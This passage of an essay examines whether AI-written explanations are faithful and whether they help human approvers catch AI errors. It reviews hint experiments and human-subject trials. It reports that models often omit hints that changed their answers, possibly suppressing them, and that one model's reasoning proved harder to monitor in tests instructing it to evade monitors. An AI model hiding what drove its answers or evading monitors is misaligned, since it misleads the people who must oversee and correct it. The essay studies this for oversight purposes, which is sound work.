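Language models can describe their reasons in fluent prose, which feature attributions don't do. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that this prose doesn't explain the output. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts a likely continuation of the text. If it has no access to what happened inside it during the first run, it can describe that process correctly only by luck. Sarkar calls such replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe. They are no more reliable than any other output, which is why it was useless for some New York lawyers to ask a chatbot whether its own citations were real.

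Sarkar still thinks the replies can be useful if the interface labels them accurately. The system could display a notice that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer for the user to think through. The pharmacist would lose very little, because she was going to test the arguments anyway.

His argument depends on whether models really lack access to their own workings, which has to be tested by experiment. It also seems less suited to a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer, because that text can affect the answer. The text may still leave out other things that affected the answer.

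### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. They ignore cases where the answer doesn't change.

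Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now very old. They reordered the options in the worked examples before each question so that the right answer was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The pattern never appeared in the written reasoning, which instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

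Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 with models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a signer can't treat length as a sign of honesty.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with public weights. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. These figures are uncertain because they depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

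Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it. The final answers may also omit it because they are short and leave most things out. In either case, a signer who sees only the final answer and the reasons attached to it will usually not learn that the hint influenced the model.

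A hospital could run the same test by adding a line to some old records saying that a consultant favours stopping apixaban, then checking whether the recommendation changes and whether the rationale mentions the consultant. If the recommendation changed but the rationale cited only haemoglobin, the pharmacist could be misled, even if haemoglobin was a good reason to stop the drug. She might treat the consultant's note and the system's recommendation as two independent opinions, when the recommendation was based on the note.

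### Does leaving out the hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's computation is spread over many components, so any short description must leave some of it out. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, which suggests that the written steps had contributed to the answer even though they omitted the hint.

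They also had models answer the same question many times. With the professor's hint, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes from hint tests that written reasoning has nothing to do with the answer. But it is less reassuring for a signer, who normally sees one explanation, not 16. If that explanation omits the factor she needed to know about, the accuracy of the rest doesn't help her.

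Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and no relevant cause is missing. By that definition, the highlighted snow would be unfaithful even if it accurately showed what the model used, because relying on snow is bad reasoning. It's better to judge soundness separately from faithfulness, but the other two conditions are still useful. In one of their examples, a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Someone checking the reasoning line by line would find a real error and might reject a correct answer.

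They also found that the distinction is easy to neglect. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Hint tests also yield less evidence as models stop falling for the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't rely on tricking the model. If an explanation describes how a model decides, someone who reads it should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar cases.

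They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation. Other AI models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

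If the predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the score would be 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%. The score ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. Every model's explanations helped on average, including those from recent models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Among the stronger models in each family, the average scores were 30% to 36% with the models' own explanations and 28% to 33% with the substitutes. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This counts against the strict form of Sarkar's claim, since the models seem to have some inside knowledge of how they decide. But an outsider who knew only the question and the answer could write an explanation nearly as informative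 about the model.

In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation was so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. Scores also differed widely between subjects, with 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Zhu and colleagues note that predicting what a model will do is different from judging whether its answer is right. For example, a reader could have predicted the wolf classifier's answers perfectly from the word "snow" without knowing whether they were right.

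Written reasoning may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo quotes the model's safety card as calling the difference "substantial". Monitoring here means reading the reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors. That evidence doesn't show how faithfully Astra would explain an ordinary medical recommendation.

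Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. They fear that other companies will take the technique further, until no human can follow the reasoning steps. If that happened, the pharmacist could still test a good argument for stopping apixaban, but she would have even less evidence that the argument produced the recommendation.

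### Is faithfulness irrelevant to a single answer?

Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning "largely irrelevant" to judging a single recommendation. But they accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or predict how it will behave elsewhere.

For the pharmacist this is mostly right, because she can test the medical argument directly. Barez and colleagues describe a similar view, that an explanation based on textbook medicine still helps a doctor verify a diagnosis even if the model copied the diagnosis from similar cases in its training data. They reply that such explanations invite too much trust and can hide biases. Too much trust is a danger only if the doctor stops checking, but biases can stay hidden even if she checks everything.

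A signer who has to rule out a forbidden ground, such as race, needs to know what caused the system's recommendation as well as whether its stated reasons are true. Suppose Herbert, the manager deciding on April's application, is told by the system to reject her because she has less experience than three other applicants. He checks the CVs and finds that she does. But the system might mention thin experience only when an applicant is Black, and praise white applicants with equally thin experience for their potential. Every stated reason would then pass Herbert's check, and the company would still be discriminating.

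Mayne and colleagues found a similar case when they gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. The principle sounds neutral, and nobody could have learned from the first explanation alone that the model didn't apply it consistently.

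They discovered it by changing one fact and running the model again, which Herbert's company could do with April's application. It would have to run each version several times, since a model can give different answers to the same question. It would also have to decide what to change. Changing a stated race would leave her university and postcode in place, and the system might be using those.

Some evidence about race is reassuring. When Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common, but changing their education or occupation did. They conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, and that the misleading explanations did not conceal a social bias. But this result is an average over many cases, so it doesn't rule out a misleading explanation in the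 single case Herbert has to answer for.

Which property a signer needs therefore depends on what she is claiming.

| The signer's claim | Does she need a checkable explanation? | Does she need a faithful one? |
|---|---|---|
| "I followed the steps and they hold." | Yes | No |
| "I confirmed the result by other means." | No | No |
| "The system is reliable on cases like this, and I see no sign that this one is an exception." | No | No, but it could reveal an exception |
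| "These were the system's reasons." | No | Yes |
| "Race played no part in the recommendation." | It wouldn't be enough | Yes, and it must leave out no relevant cause |

Faithful explanations also help whoever vouches for the system's reliability. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on test posts from the same collection. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. On web pages from outside that collection, it was right only 57.3% of the time. A hospital that certified a system on its test score alone could likewise approve one that relies on irrelevant details, and its pharmacists would have no way of noticing.

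### Looking inside the model

Researchers can look for what influenced a model's answer by changing or removing some of the activity inside the network and checking whether the output changes. If they can connect that activity to a step in the written explanation, they can test whether the answer depended on that step. This general kind of tracing showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't simply add 36 and 59 by carrying.

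Barez and colleagues, writing in mid-2025, thought these methods promising but incomplete. Interfering with one part of a network can have side effects that make the result hard to interpret. Models also often have several routes to the same answer. A model might find the square root of 144 by recalling that 12 × 12 is 144, by calculating, and by matching similar problems, all at once. If researchers block one route, the others might still produce the answer, even if the model normally uses the blocked one. Much of the evidence came from models far smaller than those a hospital or employer would now buy.

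These limits matter more for a claim that race had no influence on April's ranking than for a claim that it had some. An investigator can show influence by finding one route, but showing that there was none means ruling out every route, including those that run through her university, her postcode and combinations of details that nobody has thought to examine. Barez and colleagues describe no method that can do this for a single decision. Without one, Herbert could truthfully sign, at most, a statement that the company tested for an effect of race in specified ways and found none.

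## Do explanations help experts catch the AI's mistakes?

On the evidence so far, explanations seldom help people catch an AI's mistakes. In most experiments that separate right advice from wrong, people who see an explanation accept more of the right advice, but they also accept more of the wrong advice or catch about as many errors as they would without one. Because the AI in these experiments is usually right, people's overall accuracy can go up even when they get no better at spotting errors.

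Bansal and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Crowd workers judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but explanations did not improve them further, because they made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

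Two years later, Jabbour and colleagues published a trial with 457 hospital clinicians in *JAMA*. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, which might have alerted them to the bias. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

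### Medical students and wrong prescriptions

More recent experiments have mostly tested rationales written by language models. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 257 medical students in Wuhan, China, in their fourth to sixth years. Each student read 15 exam questions that described a patient and asked which of five drugs to prescribe. For each question, they divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Half of the students also saw the reasons for the advice. The AI was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had averaged 61.7% on ten similar questions without help.

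Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of points a student gave to the correct drug. Explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI's advice was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, students who saw explanations were 3.3 percentage points more accurate overall.

Explanations that raise accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI's advice is right and lower it by 4.9 points when the advice is wrong would raise average accuracy for any AI that is right more than 44% of the time (4.9 / 11.2). Hardly anyone would use a system worse than that, so nearly every system would pass a test of average accuracy, even if its explanations made errors harder to catch. A hospital might still accept missing more of the AI's errors in exchange for higher average accuracy. On these figures, explanations would do more harm than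 good only if the cases the AI got wrong were at least three and a half times as serious as the ones it got right.

The effect depended heavily on what the student had thought before seeing the advice.

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
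| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The second row shows the cases that justify having a human approver, where the student had the right answer and the AI did not. These students did 14.4 points worse when the AI explained its recommendation. But much of the harm came from the recommendation itself, since even without an explanation, students who had initially favoured the correct drug gave it barely a third of their points after the AI disagreed. Removing the explanation would have made students better at overseeing the AI, but still not good at it.

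In the third row, explanations helped students correct their own mistakes. Those who had chosen the wrong drug were much more willing to give it up when they saw why the AI recommended another. They did not use the explanations to correct the AI's mistakes.

When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy most among students who scored well but were suitably unsure of themselves, a group Khanna and colleagues call "humble experts". Their accuracy fell by 12.4 points, while their gain was only 3.6 points. If that gain applies to right advice, and the AI was right for them as often as for everyone else, explanations lowered this group's accuracy by about 0.7 points on average. Students who knew less but felt certain benefited most. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis, and the "experts" were students, so the results are weak evidence about senior doctors. But they suggest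 that a hospital shouldn't assume a persuasive explanation can't mislead its most careful staff.

Khanna and colleagues also tested whether showing uncertainty helps. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the AI's top two drugs with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points in the group that saw probabilities and by 3.1 points in the group that saw a single recommendation, though the smaller drop was not statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing probabilities worsens the harm from explanations.

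That conclusion is misleading if readers take it as a reason to hide the probabilities. After wrong advice with an explanation, students who saw probabilities still gave the correct drug 11.6% of their points, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single recommendation. Their share fell further because it started higher, at 18.2% rather than 10.4%. When the AI was right and its advice came with an explanation, showing probabilities lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 91.7%.

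### Agreeing more without judging better

The students could reject the AI's drug and still choose another wrong one, so their accuracy doesn't show how often they rejected wrong advice. An experiment with only two possible answers avoids this problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had some experience buying or assessing used cars, but none were professional dealers. Each participant saw photographs and specifications of 16 cars, along with advice from GPT-5.1. Three independent car experts had decided the correct answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right about 75% of them.

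Participants accepted correct advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These figures can go into the earlier formula for what an approval adds. The error rate *e* is 25%. Without explanations, participants rejected 40.0% of wrong advice (*d*) and 30.1% of right advice (*f*), so 22.2% of the advice they approved was wrong. With explanations, *d* was 37.7% and *f* was 25.4%, so 21.8% of the advice they approved was wrong. If they had approved everything unread, 25% of it would have been wrong. Their review therefore lowered the share of wrong advice among approvals slightly, and by almost the same amount with or without explanations.

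Suppose the pharmacist rejected recommendations at these rates and her system was wrong 5% of the time. Explanations would reduce the share of her approved recommendations that were wrong from 4.3% to 4.2%. She would approve more recommendations with explanations, which would save work, but the ones she approved would be hardly any safer for patients.

Explanations improved participants' accuracy from about 62.5% to 65.4%. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had always agreed with the AI, so almost anything that made them agree more often would have helped. When they overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The explanations mainly made participants agree with the AI more often, but an employer who looked only at accuracy might conclude that they had made its staff better judges of car prices.

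The experiment can't rule out a modest effect of explanations on catching errors, because each participant saw only four pieces of wrong advice. The results are consistent with explanations lowering the rate of correct overrides to roughly 32% or raising it to roughly 44%.

Mishra and colleagues also tried a different kind of transparency, running the AI separately on the photographs and the specifications and showing some participants both verdicts beside the overall recommendation. For the pharmacist, this would be like seeing one verdict from the blood tests and another from the nursing notes. The researchers hoped people would look harder when the two verdicts disagreed.

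Participants made much the same decisions whether or not they could see that the two verdicts disagreed. Seeing the verdicts agree made them more willing to accept the recommendation. Across all cases, showing both verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered correct overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The drop in correct overrides was statistically significant, unlike the corresponding change for explanations. Agreement didn't indicate accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen cars for which the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Outside the laboratory, agreement between two sources often does indicate accuracy, so the participants' response to it was reasonable. It is more worrying that they barely changed their decisions when they saw the verdicts disagree.

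*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, by Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), varied how persuasive the AI's explanations were meant to be. The researchers recruited 320 people through the online research platform Prolific, and each person judged 20 cases from short tables of facts. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and half predicted whether a school student would pass a course. They saw either GPT-4o's prediction alone or its prediction with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive rationale. The AI was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the instructions it received. Participants found out after each case whether they had been right.

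Marusich and colleagues predicted, in a preregistration, that accuracy would fall as the rationales became more persuasive, but it hardly changed. Participants followed the AI more often when it gave reasons, whether it was right or wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive rationales slowed people down and made them slightly worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, though this needs confirming. The stable accuracy is mildly reassuring, but participants had a big advantage over most signers because they learned the correct answer straight after every decision.

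### Screening health innovations at MIT

A field experiment led by Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington comes closer to professional work. It was run with MIT Solve, a programme that holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. 228 people screened 48 real entries to a 2024 challenge on health equity and made 3,002 decisions on whether to advance an entry. One group had no AI, the second saw only GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the entry, and the third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

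*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the latest version of the paper, which reports that AI recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. Screeners who saw rationales were especially likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection, even when it was wrong. As a result, they rejected more entries that an independent expert panel thought should go forward. The researchers say that the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person spots a bad recommendation and ignores it.

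Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the same paper, reports that screeners in both AI groups agreed with the AI about 75% of the time. Screeners who never saw its recommendations reached the same decision 54% of the time, so seeing a recommendation changed roughly one decision in five. Agreement was about the same with and without rationales, so the two AI groups seem to differ mainly in their rejections. Rationales also reduced the opposite error of passing weak entries. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on the competition, but at an early stage a weak entry that passes usually gets another look, while a rejected one may not.

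The researchers' account of their results has changed over time. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) stressed that screeners followed recommendations with rationales 12 percentage points more often than bare ones on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement. They found no significant difference on objective criteria. In 2025, the conference paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* reported that both AI groups did better than the group without AI, but that rationales brought no further improvement. Only the latest version reports that recommendations with rationales did not improve decisions at all. The number of screeners and entries is the same in each version, so the changes presumably come from the analysis. The only conclusion both later versions support is that rationales made people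 more compliant and brought no benefit over a bare recommendation.

"Quality" here means agreement with a benchmark set by four human experts, because nobody could know which projects would succeed. So a screener who rejected an entry that the panel liked may have been right. This problem is common in expert work, and more serious here than in the prescription experiment, where each question had one correct answer.

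Press accounts also overstate the screeners' expertise. Wright describes them as 228 experienced evaluators, but according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 were experts and 156 were community screeners without that expertise. The 2024 version found similar effects in both groups. This is some of the best evidence that expertise alone doesn't protect people from a persuasive rationale, although with only 72 experts, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

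### Confidence that the explanation hasn't earned

People may accept wrong advice more readily because an explanation makes them too confident in the AI. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared language models' confidence in their answers, measured inside the model, with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

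The gap narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. This is encouraging, but it depends on that confidence being a good indicator of when the model is wrong, which it often wasn't in the models that Zhu and colleagues tested.

Khanna and colleagues inferred each student's confidence in the AI from how far the student moved towards its recommendation, calculating how accurate the student would have to think the AI was to move that far. Without explanations, students acted as if they thought the AI was 83.9% accurate when its recommendation was right and 75.8% accurate when it was wrong. With explanations, the figures rose to 88.2% and 79.2%. All four are above the AI's true accuracy of about 73%, and the researchers treat this gap as overreliance.

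The figures for right advice could reflect successful checking as well as misplaced trust, because a student who recognises a sound argument for a drug should be more than 73% confident in the recommendation. But if the students had been checking successfully, explanations should have lowered their confidence in wrong advice. Instead, the explanations raised it by 3.4 points.

Khanna and colleagues attribute this to the way language models write. A person who is unsure of an answer often hesitates or hedges, and listeners use these signs to judge how reliable the answer is. The researchers argue that a language model writes equally fluent reasons whether it is right or wrong. In their mathematical model of how people update their beliefs, they assume that explanations of right and wrong advice are equally convincing on average. That may be roughly true for GPT-4o on exam questions, but it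 needn't be true for every system. A developer could try to make explanations of right advice more convincing than explanations of wrong advice, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their prover-verifier games.

People can also find an explanation convincing without acting on it. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn feature attributions into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the attributions alone in 93% of cases, and their understanding of the model tended to improve greatly. Yet they agreed with the model's decisions no more often than before. So a rationale doesn't always make users more likely to follow the model, but a better understanding of the model doesn't prove that they make better decisions.

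### When explanations did help

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), which reports five experiments with 731 people in total, including the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues mentioned earlier. Explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made little difference on easy ones.

Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to the effort involved. A person can solve the maze, check the explanation, or accept the answer without checking. Checking the explanation saves no effort when the maze is easy, but it becomes worthwhile when the maze is hard and the explanation is simple. They also found that people relied less on wrong answers when explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers earned them more money.

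This could account for some of the failures elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Examining the summary and explanation was as difficult as reading the passage, so it isn't surprising that people accepted the AI's answer instead of checking it. The medical students were in a similar position, since examining an argument for atorvastatin requires much the same knowledge as choosing the drug.

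Effort can't be the whole reason, though. The used-car experiment made everyone look at each car for at least 20 seconds, and a short rationale is easy to read. But participants still had to decide whether the price was fair, and they couldn't check that from any detail in the rationale the way someone can check a maze solution by following a highlighted path.

A few other results support the same conclusion as the mazes. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on the AI's wrong answers in particular. A reader can spot an inconsistency without knowing the right answer. In another experiment they cite, feature attributions led people to adopt more of the right advice without overriding any less of the wrong advice. This is a benefit with no measured downside, though it doesn't show that people got better at detecting errors.

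In the 2024 version of their MIT Solve study, Lane and colleagues used mouse movements to estimate how closely each screener had looked at the AI's recommendations to reject an entry. Screeners who looked more closely overrode the AI more often on objective criteria, such as whether an entry met a stated requirement, particularly if they had a rationale to read. On subjective criteria, they agreed with the AI more often. One possible reason is that a rationale about a stated requirement gives the reader something definite to check against the entry. But people who look closely may differ in other ways from people who don't, and an override is only useful if the AI was wrong.

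Explanations may be worth providing even if they have no effect on error detection. If a system is more accurate than the people using it, explanations that make them accept more of its advice will improve their decisions on average, as they did for the medical students. But if the benefit comes only from greater acceptance, the employer could get the same benefit by telling staff to follow the system, and should then stop describing their approval as a check.

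### Experts, time and consequences

Unlike most of these participants, the pharmacist is a qualified expert, can look for more evidence if she has time, and will be expected to answer for the result. Few experiments include all three conditions.

| Experiment | Participants | What they could check | What was at stake for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Practising hospital clinicians | A written case with a chest X-ray | No patient's care depended on the answer |
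| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Online participants | The maze itself | A bonus for correct answers in one experiment |
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | The exam question, in a session of about an hour | Payment and a charity donation that rose with accuracy |
| Lane and colleagues | 72 experts and 156 community screeners | A real competition entry | A part in screening real projects |
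| Marusich and colleagues | Online participants | A short table of facts | A fixed payment of $5 |
| Mishra and colleagues | People with used-car experience, but no dealers | Photographs and specifications, for at least 20 seconds | A fixed payment of £2.50 |

The clinicians in the *JAMA* trial had the right expertise but were answering a survey. The medical students had a financial incentive to be accurate, and their success also raised money for ALS patients, but nobody could ask them to justify a prescription afterwards. The experts at MIT Solve were judging real entries, which makes their task the closest match to a signer's work, but their mistakes could not kill a patient or lead a regulator to investigate. None of these experiments clearly gave experts time to investigate and also held them accountable for mistakes.

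It's hard to say which way this biases the results. A professional who expects to answer for her decision may read a rationale more critically than someone earning a fixed fee. But she may also be more likely to defer to the system, because she is busier, more tired, or worried about having to explain why she ignored it if it turns out to be right.

The effect of expertise is uncertain too. Some of the more competent medical students were harmed most by explanations of wrong advice, while the experts and non-experts at MIT Solve behaved much alike. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and laypeople both made diagnostic decisions from images of skin lesions. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that the help they received included AI predictions alone and text explanations from a language model, and that adding explanations could do more harm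 than good in some situations. Testing both groups is useful because a layperson has little to go on except the explanation, whereas a doctor can compare it with lesions she has seen before. Results from laypeople may therefore exaggerate how easily an explanation would mislead a doctor.

Errors were also more common in these experiments than a signer is likely to find at work. The AI was wrong in about a quarter to a third of cases in the three experiments with prescriptions, used cars, and predictions about income and school results. A hospital would probably not buy a system that bad. If a system is wrong only once in 50 cases, the pharmacist may go for days without seeing an error, and she could easily stop looking for them. In that respect, the experiments may overstate how well people would catch errors at work.

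Explanation methods are rarely tested on people. Bug's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima* reports that researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory went through 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade and found only 126 that supported their claims with such tests. That is 0.7%, while the researchers had expected 30% to 40%. Many papers don't need a test on people, for example if they only propose a faster way to calculate feature attributions. But a hospital choosing an explanation method will rarely find evidence that it has helped anyone catch a mistake, let alone that it has helped a pharmacist with other orders waiting.

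Most of the experiments also put everything a participant needed on one screen. The medical students couldn't order another blood test, and the people judging used cars couldn't inspect the engine. But the pharmacist can phone the ward and ask whether the man has had an operation. A rationale about falling haemoglobin could help her catch an error by prompting that call, even if she finds the rationale entirely convincing. It could also do more damage than these experiments could measure if it reassures her enough that she doesn't call.

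## Does being held to account make experts check more carefully?

Being held to account makes people check more carefully only under certain conditions. It helps most if they know before they decide that someone well informed will ask how they reached the decision. People who can guess which answer their questioner wants tend to give it. People who face questions only afterwards tend to defend what they have already done, and hospitals and employers often question a signer only after something has gone wrong.

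### Which kinds of accountability work

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the psychological research and concluded that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, know the subject reasonably well, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how they decided than in the result. Tetlock later told Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" have this effect.

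Each of these conditions removes an easier alternative to thinking. Someone who knows what the audience believes can agree with it, and someone who has already committed to a decision can look for arguments in its favour. Suppose the pharmacist knows that her manager championed the new AI system. She can justify any approval by pointing to the system, but she will need a good argument for every rejection. Making her more accountable to this manager might lead her to approve more recommendations without checking any of them more carefully.

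The audience's preferences matter in practice too. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) studied account and creative staff in advertising who made predictions using market research and their own judgement. Accountability led the account staff to give the research more weight, but it affected the creative staff differently. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla warn that managers who use algorithms can make worse decisions when they anticipate a third party's preferences.

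An employer can hold people accountable for how they decided (process accountability) or for whether they turned out to be right (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the experiments and finds that most favour process accountability, but it also finds blind spots in that research. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people accountable for accuracy did better than people accountable for their method, and their lead grew over time.

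Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, so they can learn from being judged on results. The pharmacist seldom finds out, and a single bad outcome may be bad luck, so there is good reason to ask her how she decided. But how well process accountability works depends on the questions asked. If the hospital only checks that she ticked a box marked "reviewed", she has a reason to tick it but no further reason to open the patient's record.

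### Accountability in a flight simulator

Some of the most relevant experiments come from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one in which 80 students completed simulated flight tasks, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond to the gauges and the map. They knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the instruments were always right.

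The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall (88.67 out of 100, compared with 83.68), so a supervisor who looked only at the total would have concluded that they were paying closer attention.

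Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) whether accountability would reduce such errors. The researchers told some students that they would have to explain and justify their performance, and varied which part of it each group had to justify. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as following the target, did not have this effect. So a hospital shouldn't expect its pharmacists to catch more errors because it holds them accountable for how quickly they clear orders.

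The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance, but whether the pilots themselves felt accountable did matter. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers parallel studies of students and commercial pilots, reports that participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

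This second finding is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Imposed accountability may have had no effect because pilots already expect to answer for a flight, so a researcher's request to justify themselves adds little. The same is probably true of pharmacists and radiologists, which would make the students' results a poor guide to how another reminder would affect a signer.

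In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested whether reminding people that they are responsible for a hiring decision makes them check an AI's assessments more. Participants used a dashboard with AI assessments of job applicants and could open more detailed screens to verify them. Some received a warning that the system could make errors, some received the reminder about responsibility, and the rest received only general information. The warning made people check more, but the reminder did not. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

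According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, the experiment had 93 participants, or about 31 for each kind of information, so it could have missed a modest effect of the reminder. Still, the difference makes sense, because "The system often misreads falling haemoglobin after surgery" tells the pharmacist which entry to open first, while "You are responsible" doesn't give her anything to look for.

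### Choosing not to see the explanation

Incentives can make people avoid an explanation even when it is free. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Alex Chan (2026), an economist at Harvard Business School (not the Chan who wrote about black-box medical decisions), had people act as loan officers for a private American lender, with real loans of $10,000 at stake. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that 2,512 people took part online. In each pair of unemployed borrowers they considered, an AI system rated one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the system and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both loans.

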